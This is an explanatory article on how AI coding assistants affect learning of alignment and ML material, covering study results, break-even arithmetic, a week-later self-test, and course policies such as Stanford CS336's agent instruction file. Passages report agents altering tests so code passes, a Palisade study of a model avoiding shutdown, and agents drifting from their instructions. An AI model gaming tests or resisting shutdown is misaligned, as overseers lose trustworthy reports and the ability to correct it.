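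In the final phase, people who had asked for help placed 3.42 objects correctly per minute, compared with 3.86 for people who hadn't. Wu and colleagues also used everyone's scores from the middle phase to predict their final scores. On average, the predictions were 0.22 objects per minute too high for people who had asked for help and 0.15 too low for the others. A learner who judges their own ability by how well they work with an assistant makes much the same prediction.

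An error of 0.22 is only about 6 per cent of those people's final score. But each request revealed just one of six positions, whereas a coding agent can write the whole function, so the error could be larger for someone who delegates exercises to one.

The comparison of 3.42 with 3.86 is weaker evidence that help did harm, because participants chose whether to ask. Wu and colleagues did randomise whether help was available and how much it cost. People without access to help improved by 1.95 objects per minute between the first and last phases, people with expensive help by 1.66, and people with cheap help by 1.32. These differences are in the same direction but could be due to chance. The clearest result was that, at the end, people who'd had cheap help were as accurate as the rest but slower, taking about 112 seconds per puzzle compared with 92 for people who'd had none.

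Written work can mislead learners too. In a study of 117 people by Yizhou Fan and colleagues, those who used ChatGPT wrote better essays but didn't gain more knowledge of the subject than the others. The study was too small to rule out a modest difference in knowledge. Still, when a learner polishes a paper summary with a model, the quality of the summary isn't a reliable sign of how well they understand the paper.

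### When a lower score is worth the time saved

Suppose a learner who uses an assistant scores 17 per cent lower on a later unaided test. The Turkish pupils with the ordinary chatbot had a loss of this size. If we judge study by the score it produces per hour, the learner breaks even when study time also falls by 17 per cent:

(0.83 × score) / (0.83 × time) = score / time

A learner who would score 80 after ten hours alone would gain 8 points an hour. With the assistant they score 66.4, so they need to finish in 8.3 hours to match that rate. Finishing in seven hours would give them 9.5 points an hour, but taking nine would give them only 7.4.

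The developers who learned Trio fell well short of this. They scored about a quarter lower than the control group but finished only two minutes sooner, a time saving of about 8 per cent.

Misjudging the time can reverse the conclusion about whether the assistant is worthwhile. If the learner who would need ten hours alone misjudged time as badly as METR's first group of developers did, they would believe the assistant cut the work to eight hours when it really took 11.9. They would think they had gained 8.3 points an hour, which would make the assistant just worthwhile, but the actual rate would be 5.6 points an hour.

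The calculation also assumes that scores grow in proportion to time, so that half the hours would bring half the score. This is unlikely, because learners often gain more in the first few hours on a topic than in the last few. Someone who stopped early without an assistant would probably have kept more than a proportional share of their score. To break even, the assistant has to get the learner to 66.4 points at least as fast as they would have got there alone, and that time depends on the shape of the learning curve.

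| How the score grows without an assistant | Hours needed alone to reach 66.4 | Saving needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to time | 8.3 | 17% |
| With the square root of time (quickly, then slowly) | 6.9 | 31% |
| With the square of time (slowly, then quickly) | 9.1 | 9% |

The last row could describe a topic that makes little sense until several ideas fit together. Nobody has measured these curves for alignment exercises, so 17 per cent is only a rough guide. It is probably too low for practice with diminishing returns.

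The saving needed also depends on what the learner already knew. If they would have scored 30 without studying, they gained 50 points from ten hours alone and 36.4 from the assisted hours. That is 27 per cent less learning, so they need to save 27 per cent of their time to make up for it.

Points on a test also aren't interchangeable. A learner who saves three hours studying attention and spends them on reinforcement learning may have the same total score as someone who did neither topic faster, but they will be slower at every later exercise that relies on attention. Learners also don't always spend the saved hours studying. But a learner who delegates the code in a 30-hour research sprint may not be trying to learn PyTorch, in which case a coding test would be the wrong measure of what they got from it.

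The 17 per cent figure comes from schoolchildren. Someone who uses an assistant only for explanations may lose nothing, in which case any time saved is a gain. Learners can estimate their own figure, which matters more than anyone else's.

### A test to take a week later

The simplest way to get that figure is to write a function again a week later without the assistant. The learner picks an important function from the set, such as attention, and schedules the test in their calendar. Before closing the notebook, they write down how long the set took, whether they expect to pass, and how many minutes they expect to need.

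On the day, they open a file containing only the function's documentation and ARENA's test. They turn off autocomplete and the chat, and keep their old code and the published solution closed. They can consult PyTorch's documentation, because the aim is to find out whether they can work out which axis the softmax runs along, and remembering function names matters much less. They stop when the test passes, or after a limit such as 45 minutes.

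The delay matters because an hour after finishing, a learner may still remember what the code looked like and be able to reproduce it without following the reasoning. A week later, they have to reconstruct more of it. A learner who still suspects they have memorised the code can change the task slightly, for example by requiring the function to ignore padding.

A failed test shows the learner what to practise. Someone who couldn't start should go back to the explanation of attention, while someone who got everything right except the axis needs practice with shapes. Learners should also note when they pass in 20 minutes after predicting 10. After several tests, they will know whether their predictions are usually too optimistic.

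A learner can use the same records to judge whether the assistant is worth using. For example, someone who tosses a coin before each of eight sets, as suggested earlier, might do four with hints only and four with unrestricted help.

| | Hours spent | Functions rewritten a week later | Functions per ten hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hints only | 48 | 3 of 4 | 0.6 |
| Unrestricted help | 32 | 2 of 4 | 0.6 |

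In this made-up example, the unrestricted sets took a third less time, but the learner could rewrite a third fewer functions, so the two methods tie on functions learned per hour. One more success or failure would break the tie, so eight sets are too few to show which method is better. They can show a large difference, such as passing every test after hints and none after unrestricted help.

It also helps learners to note how long they work before first asking for help. In the logic-puzzle study, people who spent a larger share of their time working alone before asking improved more, while the number of requests didn't predict improvement. Each extra minute alone, out of 20, went with about 1.5 per cent higher accuracy and 2.5 per cent faster answers at the end. Wu and colleagues didn't assign people to wait, so those who waited may have been more determined. Learners can check whether the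 pattern holds for them by comparing their minutes alone with their results a week later.

Rewriting a function shows that the learner can implement attention, but not that they can interpret a patching experiment or choose a good research question. The equivalent test for a paper is to explain its main result a week later, without opening the paper or the chat, and then check the explanation against the text.

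## How course authors have responded

Course authors can't stop a solo learner from using an assistant, but they can change their advice, how an assistant behaves inside their assignments, the exercises, and the tests that decide grades or places. They made most of these changes in 2025 and 2026, and they disagree about many of them.

### Advice on assistants and autocomplete

ARENA's staff used to recommend doing the exercises without GitHub Copilot, because they wanted learners to work out details such as the exact matrix multiplications in attention. In February 2026, McDougall wrote that some of this still holds, but that he now leans towards more people using language models to get through the material faster and completing only the exercises that seem worthwhile.

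McDougall's advice is a personal inclination, not a course rule. ARENA's account of the May–June 2026 course gives no policy on assistants or autocomplete. Nanda is stricter about the same exercises and wants learners to use a model only as a tutor. McDougall's advice also depends on learners choosing the right exercises. Someone who dislikes tensor shapes may decide that the exercises on them aren't worthwhile, so ARENA's importance ratings are a safer guide.

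The website McDougall launched that month has a sidebar where learners can select course material and ask a model about it, or download the material for use with another assistant. He listed this as an addition to the older site's features and didn't mention instructing the model to withhold solutions. The site can also turn a learner's preferences into a weekly and daily study plan, which gives solo learners the timetable they lack, though they still have to follow it.

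University teachers have reached opposite conclusions about AI autocomplete. In CS336, a course on building language models from scratch, Stanford strongly encourages students to turn it off. The staff have found that it makes engaging deeply with the content much harder, though they don't mind ordinary completion of function names. Northeastern University's *Policy on use of AI* (2025), for a programming course, allowed it even in early assignments where students could not have a model generate code from a description. The teachers reasoned that it saved typing "without much impact on your learning experience".

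By May 2026 they had changed their minds. Northeastern University's *Policy on use of AI* (2026) forbids tools that suggest the next line, and chat tools that answer questions, in those same assignments. A year earlier, students could use ChatGPT where they might otherwise have searched the web. Neither Stanford nor Northeastern gives data, so these are teachers' impressions, although Stanford's fits the result of the Trio trial.

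In another Northeastern University course, on building systems around language models, the teachers mark the parts of each assignment where students may use a model to help write code, and ask them to turn Copilot off for the rest. A solo learner could mark up an ARENA problem set the same way before starting it, when they aren't yet stuck and tempted to ask for the answer.

### The instruction file in CS336

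Besides giving advice, the staff of Stanford's CS336 have written instructions for the AI assistant. The course suits this because its students write at least ten times as much code as in other classes, by the staff's estimate, with little scaffolding. They build a tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), a transformer and an optimiser, then make training run efficiently across several GPUs, prepare web data, and use reinforcement learning to train a model to reason about mathematics. An optional last part covers safety alignment methods.

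People outside Stanford can follow the course through lecture recordings that the staff post on YouTube. The staff also compare GPU rental prices, which in March 2026 ran from about $5 to $7.50 an hour for one high-end chip, and advise debugging on a CPU first to save money.

The instructions are in a file named CLAUDE.md in the assignment repositories, which Claude Code reads automatically when it starts. A commenter in prakashqwerty's *AI Agent Guidelines for CS336 at Stanford*, a Hacker News thread, pointed out that the staff had also saved the text as AGENTS.md, the name other agents use.

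In the file, Stanford (2026) gives agents the role of a teaching assistant.

| Agents may | Agents may not |
|---|---|
| Explain concepts, error messages and, at a high level, algorithms | Write any Python or pseudocode |
| Point to lectures, handouts, official documentation and debugging tools | Point to other people's implementations |
| Review code that the student has written and suggest improvements in general terms | Edit the student's code, complete its TODO sections or refactor it into a finished solution |
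| Ask guiding questions about a bug | Give a solution, or the idea for one |
| Suggest sanity checks, toy examples and assertions | Run commands |

The staff also list the components that agents must not build, including tokenizers, transformer blocks, optimisers, training loops, distributed training and reinforcement learning methods. AI Beat, an unsigned news site, argues that this list clarifies the boundary, because an agent can satisfy a general instruction to be educational without changing its behaviour much.

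When a student asks for help, the agent should first find out what they tried, what they expected and what happened. It should then suggest a next step and explain why. If the student asks for finished code, the agent should refuse and offer an explanation, a debugging question or an outline too general to paste in.

### A mask example from the file

One sample conversation is about a causal mask, which stops each position in a text from drawing on later positions. A student says their mask seems wrong and asks what the mistake is. The agent asks what they have tried. After the student mentions testing a single attention layer, the agent gives three things to check: that the mask comes before the softmax, that its shape fits the table of scores, and that blocked positions get a very negative score instead of zero. It then suggests printing the scores for a three-token sequence.

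These checks are well chosen, as the two-token example from the softmax bug shows. The first token's scores were 2 for itself and 0 for the second token, which the mask should block.

| What the code does | First token's weights | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| No mask | 0.881, 0.119 | 1 |
| Sets the blocked score to 0 before softmax | 0.881, 0.119 | 1 |
| Sets the blocked weight to 0 after softmax | 0.881, 0 | 0.881 |
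| Sets the blocked score to a very negative number before softmax | 1, 0 | 1 |

In the second row, the mask does nothing because the blocked score was already zero. Checking that each row sums to one would miss this, although it would catch the problem in the third row. Printing the scores before and after masking, as the agent suggests, shows that they haven't changed.

The reply reveals more than the rules seem to allow. The staff had asked agents not to name bugs directly, and a student who had used zero now knows what to use instead. The student still has to work out which of the three faults they have, so the reply works much like a hint that narrows down the location. It also comes only after the student has described an attempt.

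Another sample seems to be a mistake. A student asks how to speed up a tokenizer whose running time grows with the square of the text's length, and the agent tells them to compare computing time with communication time and check how busy the GPUs are. That is advice for training a model on several GPUs. A simple tokenizer of this kind is slow because it rescans the whole text every time it merges a common pair of neighbouring pieces, so an agent that imitated the sample would misdirect the student.

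Some of the rules can also conflict. Agents may help students understand an approach at a high level but may not give them the idea for solving a problem, and in a course about implementing algorithms these are often the same. Stanford also lets students ask a model low-level programming questions, such as how a PyTorch function works. A chat assistant will usually answer with a line of code, which an agent in the course folder is not allowed to write. So a student who follows both sets of rules may get a more direct answer from a chat assistant than from the agent.

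### Where the ban on code came from

The Stanford staff acknowledge that another document inspired their policy. 1cg (2026) shared a sample file from their own classes in *AI Agent Guidelines* that January. In the Hacker News thread, a commenter claimed to have written the file and said they thought Stanford's policy was based on it. Much of the wording in the two documents is nearly identical.

The main difference is that 1cg lets agents write examples of two to five lines, if each illustrates one idea and uses different variable names from the assignment. The classes include assembly language, where each instruction does very little. A complete attention calculation takes about four lines of PyTorch, so the same allowance could cover a whole exercise. Stanford doesn't explain why it removed the allowance, but this would be a good reason.

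Learners who adapt either file for their own use therefore need to consider what they are practising in each exercise. In a set on attention, a single line containing the softmax gives away the part the learner most needs to think about, while five lines showing how to load a dataset give away little.

### What the file can't do

Students can edit or delete the file, or bypass it by pasting the assignment into a chat assistant. In the Hacker News thread, ritzaco compared relying on the file to releasing model answers and asking students to use them only as a teaching aid. Another commenter called the file well intentioned but useless. ritzaco would prefer assignments that agents do badly and more tests taken in a controlled room.

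Agents may also stop following the file during a long session. AI Beat raises this worry, and several programmers in the wider discussion reported seeing it with their own instructions. One teacher with a similar file informally tested a few models and found that about 30 terse lines worked better than detailed explanations and examples, which suggests that Stanford's long file may not be the best form.

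Even rare lapses matter over a session. Suppose an agent keeps to the rules in 95 per cent of its replies, and each reply is independent of the others. The chance of at least one lapse in 40 replies is

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.87

The 95 per cent figure is made up, and many lapses would do no harm. But if one reply out of 40 contains the corrected line, the student has lost the chance to solve that exercise. One programmer in the discussion recommended using a hook instead of instructions for anything that must get done, as Anthropic's documentation does.

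Supporters reply that the file gives people who want to learn a good default and is not meant to stop cheating. Without the file, a student who opens Claude Code and describes a failed test will probably get a working function, even if they only wanted a hint. AI Beat reports another commenter's point that the file shows students what the course values even if they ignore it. ritzaco's comparison also applies to how ARENA has long handled its published solutions.

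The reply is more convincing for people who study alone, because they have no grade to protect. How much difference the default makes is unknown. The University of San Francisco's *Claude Code Resources* takes the opposite approach. To get a tutor, students must copy similar instructions into each assignment themselves, so only those who already want that kind of help are likely to do it.

Solo learners would need to change at least one thing in Stanford's file. It never allows the agent to reveal the fix, and when in doubt the agent refers students to the staff, who hold office hours every weekday. Someone working through ARENA at night has nobody to ask, so they could let the agent point to the faulty line after an agreed time and give the correction some time later.

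### Exercises for people who have coding agents

McDougall has also had to justify writing exercises now that a learner can ask Claude Code to replicate a paper's results. He gives four reasons. He tests the notebooks, so learners don't lose hours to outdated libraries and broken imports. The exercises are ordered to build on what learners already know, with documentation and tests that show what each function should do. They explain why a topic matters and how it connects to other work. Finally, they teach scepticism. He thinks agents write good first versions of code and its tests, but may alter the tests in later rounds of changes so that the code passes.

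His February 2026 expansion added eight sets, three on interpretability and five in the new chapter on alignment science. Several give learners practice at questioning results. One covers a Palisade study in which a model took steps to avoid being disabled before it had finished its tasks. Learners examine whether the behaviour is misaligned or has a more ordinary explanation, such as confusion. If the model stopped resisting once its instructions made clear that shutdown took priority, confusion would be the more likely explanation.

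An agent can run such a test quickly, but someone has to think of it. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study lacked something close to that ability. They did all the engineering but drew conclusions their results didn't support.

Other new sets still have learners implement a method before using a tool for it. In the set on attribution graphs, they write code to measure how strongly one internal feature influences another and code to remove unimportant connections, then use a library that does both. Someone who has written a small version is more likely to notice when the library's output looks wrong.

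McDougall did not specify in his announcement whether models helped write the new sets, as ChatGPT had helped with some of his earlier code. He did not expect to write more in the short to medium term, but he hoped someone else would cover how to train models with deliberate flaws for research.

Exercises that train judgement are harder to check automatically. ARENA participants in June 2026 found the week on evaluations less polished than the others, with less immediate feedback on whether their work was on track. Some wanted clearer guidance on what makes an evaluation strong, including when a difference is statistically significant. This would be a bigger problem for a solo learner, since a test can catch an incorrect softmax but not an evaluation that measures the wrong thing.

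Participants also found that some of the alignment science sets took more than a day to complete comfortably. They most often asked ARENA to add agentic coding workflows, red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) together with ways to supervise models on work that people can't easily check, and more on AI control. ARENA has promised only to weigh these requests against its other commitments. For now, its participants and solo learners have to learn to use coding agents on their own or from guides such as BlueDot's.

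### A course without AI and a course built on it

Two university courses have very different rules on AI use. UNC Asheville's *System Configuration*, a page for a course on functional and event-driven programming, requires students to switch off every AI feature in their code editor. Brown University's *Syllabus and Policies* describes a course in which first- and second-year students build software with an agent such as Claude Code, and the university reimburses the $20 monthly subscription.

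| | UNC Asheville | Brown University |
|---|---|---|
| Main aim | Foundational programming skills | Finding out what skills people need to build software with agents |
| Writing code | By hand | With agents |
| AI elsewhere | Allowed as a reference for syntax and concepts | Banned in written reflections |
| If a student breaks the rule | Even accidentally accepting suggestions is a violation, but early disclosure can avoid formal penalties | No credit for the course |

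Students following UNC Asheville's page disable Copilot, Cursor and similar products, the separate setting for grey inline code suggestions, and IntelliCode, a Microsoft extension that can write whole blocks of code. They may keep the similarly named IntelliSense, which does ordinary syntax completion. The steps change often as editors gain new features, so someone who disabled Copilot last year may still get AI suggestions from their editor.

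Brown's teachers say nobody yet knows exactly what expertise people need to work with agents, and one purpose of the course is to find out. Students hand in the transcripts of their AI sessions along with their software. The teachers check whether students were trying to learn how to work with an agent or only asking it to finish the assignment. Students also spend about two hours a week reading one another's work and transcripts. Programming, journals, code reviews and discussion count equally towards the grade, and no exams count towards it.

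Although their AI policies differ, both courses ban AI from the work they use to judge what students have learned. UNC Asheville students write their own code because the course assesses whether they can program, while Brown students write their own reflections because the course assesses what they noticed while directing an agent. The same principle helps in an alignment project. A learner who wants to understand activation patching should write the patching code and explain the results without AI, but can have an agent make the plots. In a project on choosing experiments, an agent can write most of the code as long as the learner writes the hypotheses and the analysis.

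Brown also teaches students to write instruction files, but for a different purpose. Its *Resources* shares one that Shriram, an experienced programmer, uses. The file tells the agent to treat him as an expert, write typed and mostly functional code, and add tests before claiming a feature is finished. A beginner who copied it would get terse explanations and finished programs, while Stanford wants the same kind of file to do the reverse.

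Students can evade Brown's rules too, by having one model write prompts for another or by using a model to write their reflections without being detected. But faking several weeks of transcripts, code reviews and discussions takes more work than pasting in a finished function. A few other teachers have made similar changes. One has an agent log every prompt and a summary of what it did, and plans to give feedback to students who rely on it too heavily. Another held oral exams in which students explained their own code, and thought the exams worked well.

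### Applications to alignment programmes

Alignment programmes judge what people can do by their applications as well as their coursework. The programmes' rules matter to self-taught learners, who often have no degree or job in the field and have to show their skill another way.

MATS, a research fellowship that places about 120 people with mentors in each cohort, has changed its application process twice in a year. For winter 2026, people applied separately to each mentor's stream, according to MATS's *Neel Nanda stream applications due August 29*. MATS's *How well did the LLM's stream recommendations match actual rankings?* reports that the summer 2026 cohort was the first with central review, and that a language model read the applications. At the first stage, the model gave each applicant a pass or fail and recommended whether to advance them for each stream. Mentors saw the recommendations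 but made their own rankings.

For the round whose applications closed on 6 September, MATS gives applicants on its empirical track one or two standardised assessments of research taste and technical implementation before they choose streams. MATS doesn't describe this as a response to AI, but separate scores for taste and implementation would be useful when agents can do much of the implementation. Applicants should check each assessment's instructions to see whether they may use an assistant.

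Applicants to Nanda's stream of MATS do a small research project. In 2025, he asked them to spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, making progress on an interpretability problem of their choice. They could spend up to two more hours on a summary, and as long as they liked on general study beforehand. He linked to advice on using language models for research, so he evidently expected applicants to use them. He wanted to see what progress they had made and what they had learned about the problem, and told them not to rush the write-up.

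Nanda can still learn something from the 12-hour task when an agent writes the code, because applicants have to pick a question, decide which results to believe and explain them. He learns less about whether they could have written the code alone. Successful applicants go through a longer trial, which DMANET's *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025) describes as a five-week online phase for about 32 people, some of whom continue to the full programme. Trying the task could also give learners who don't plan to apply a fairer sense of their research skills than another exercise set would.

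ARENA tests programming more directly. Applicants for its May–June 2026 course took a coding test that was open from 19 March to 5 April, and the organisers interviewed candidates the following week. ARENA's description of the test includes no rule on AI assistants. An interview can show whether candidates understand the code they submitted, but ARENA doesn't describe what its interviewers ask. Applicants who had an agent do all their practice would risk facing questions about attention mechanisms without one.

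BlueDot, by contrast, tells people on its project sprint to use models for all their coding. This need not conflict with ARENA's test, because the two come at different stages, but a learner who plans to apply to ARENA after a sprint will also need to practise coding without models.

### Whether anyone has evaluated the changes

None of these courses has published a comparison between students who studied under the new arrangement and similar students who didn't. AI Beat noted in June 2026, as CS336 was ending, that nobody had measured the file's effect on the course's students. The teacher who preferred 30 lines tested whether agents obeyed the instructions, but an agent can obey them without helping anyone learn.

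The closest evidence comes from the Turkish school experiment, in which a hint-giving chatbot did no detectable harm to exam scores. Under Stanford's file, agents are also meant to give hints instead of answers. But the pupils in the experiment couldn't edit their chatbot's instructions, and teachers had contributed hints for the problems it covered, whereas CS336's agents have to come up with their own. The tokenizer sample shows that even the people writing the instructions can get a hint wrong.

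Brown may produce better evidence, since its teachers want to study how students develop these skills and may give them ungraded quizzes on concepts during the course. But without a comparison group, they will struggle to separate the effect of working with agents from the effect of everything else students learn in a semester. Northeastern could compare results from before and after it banned autocomplete in its early assignments, but the students and the models also changed between those years.

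Stanford is in a better position to run a trial because it distributes the file with each assignment. The staff could randomly leave the file out of some students' copies, then ask everyone to write a short function in a supervised room. Students could share the file or use a chat assistant instead, which would blur the difference between the groups. The trial would still measure how much students learn when the file is included by default and they are free to ignore it, which is what a course author most needs to know.
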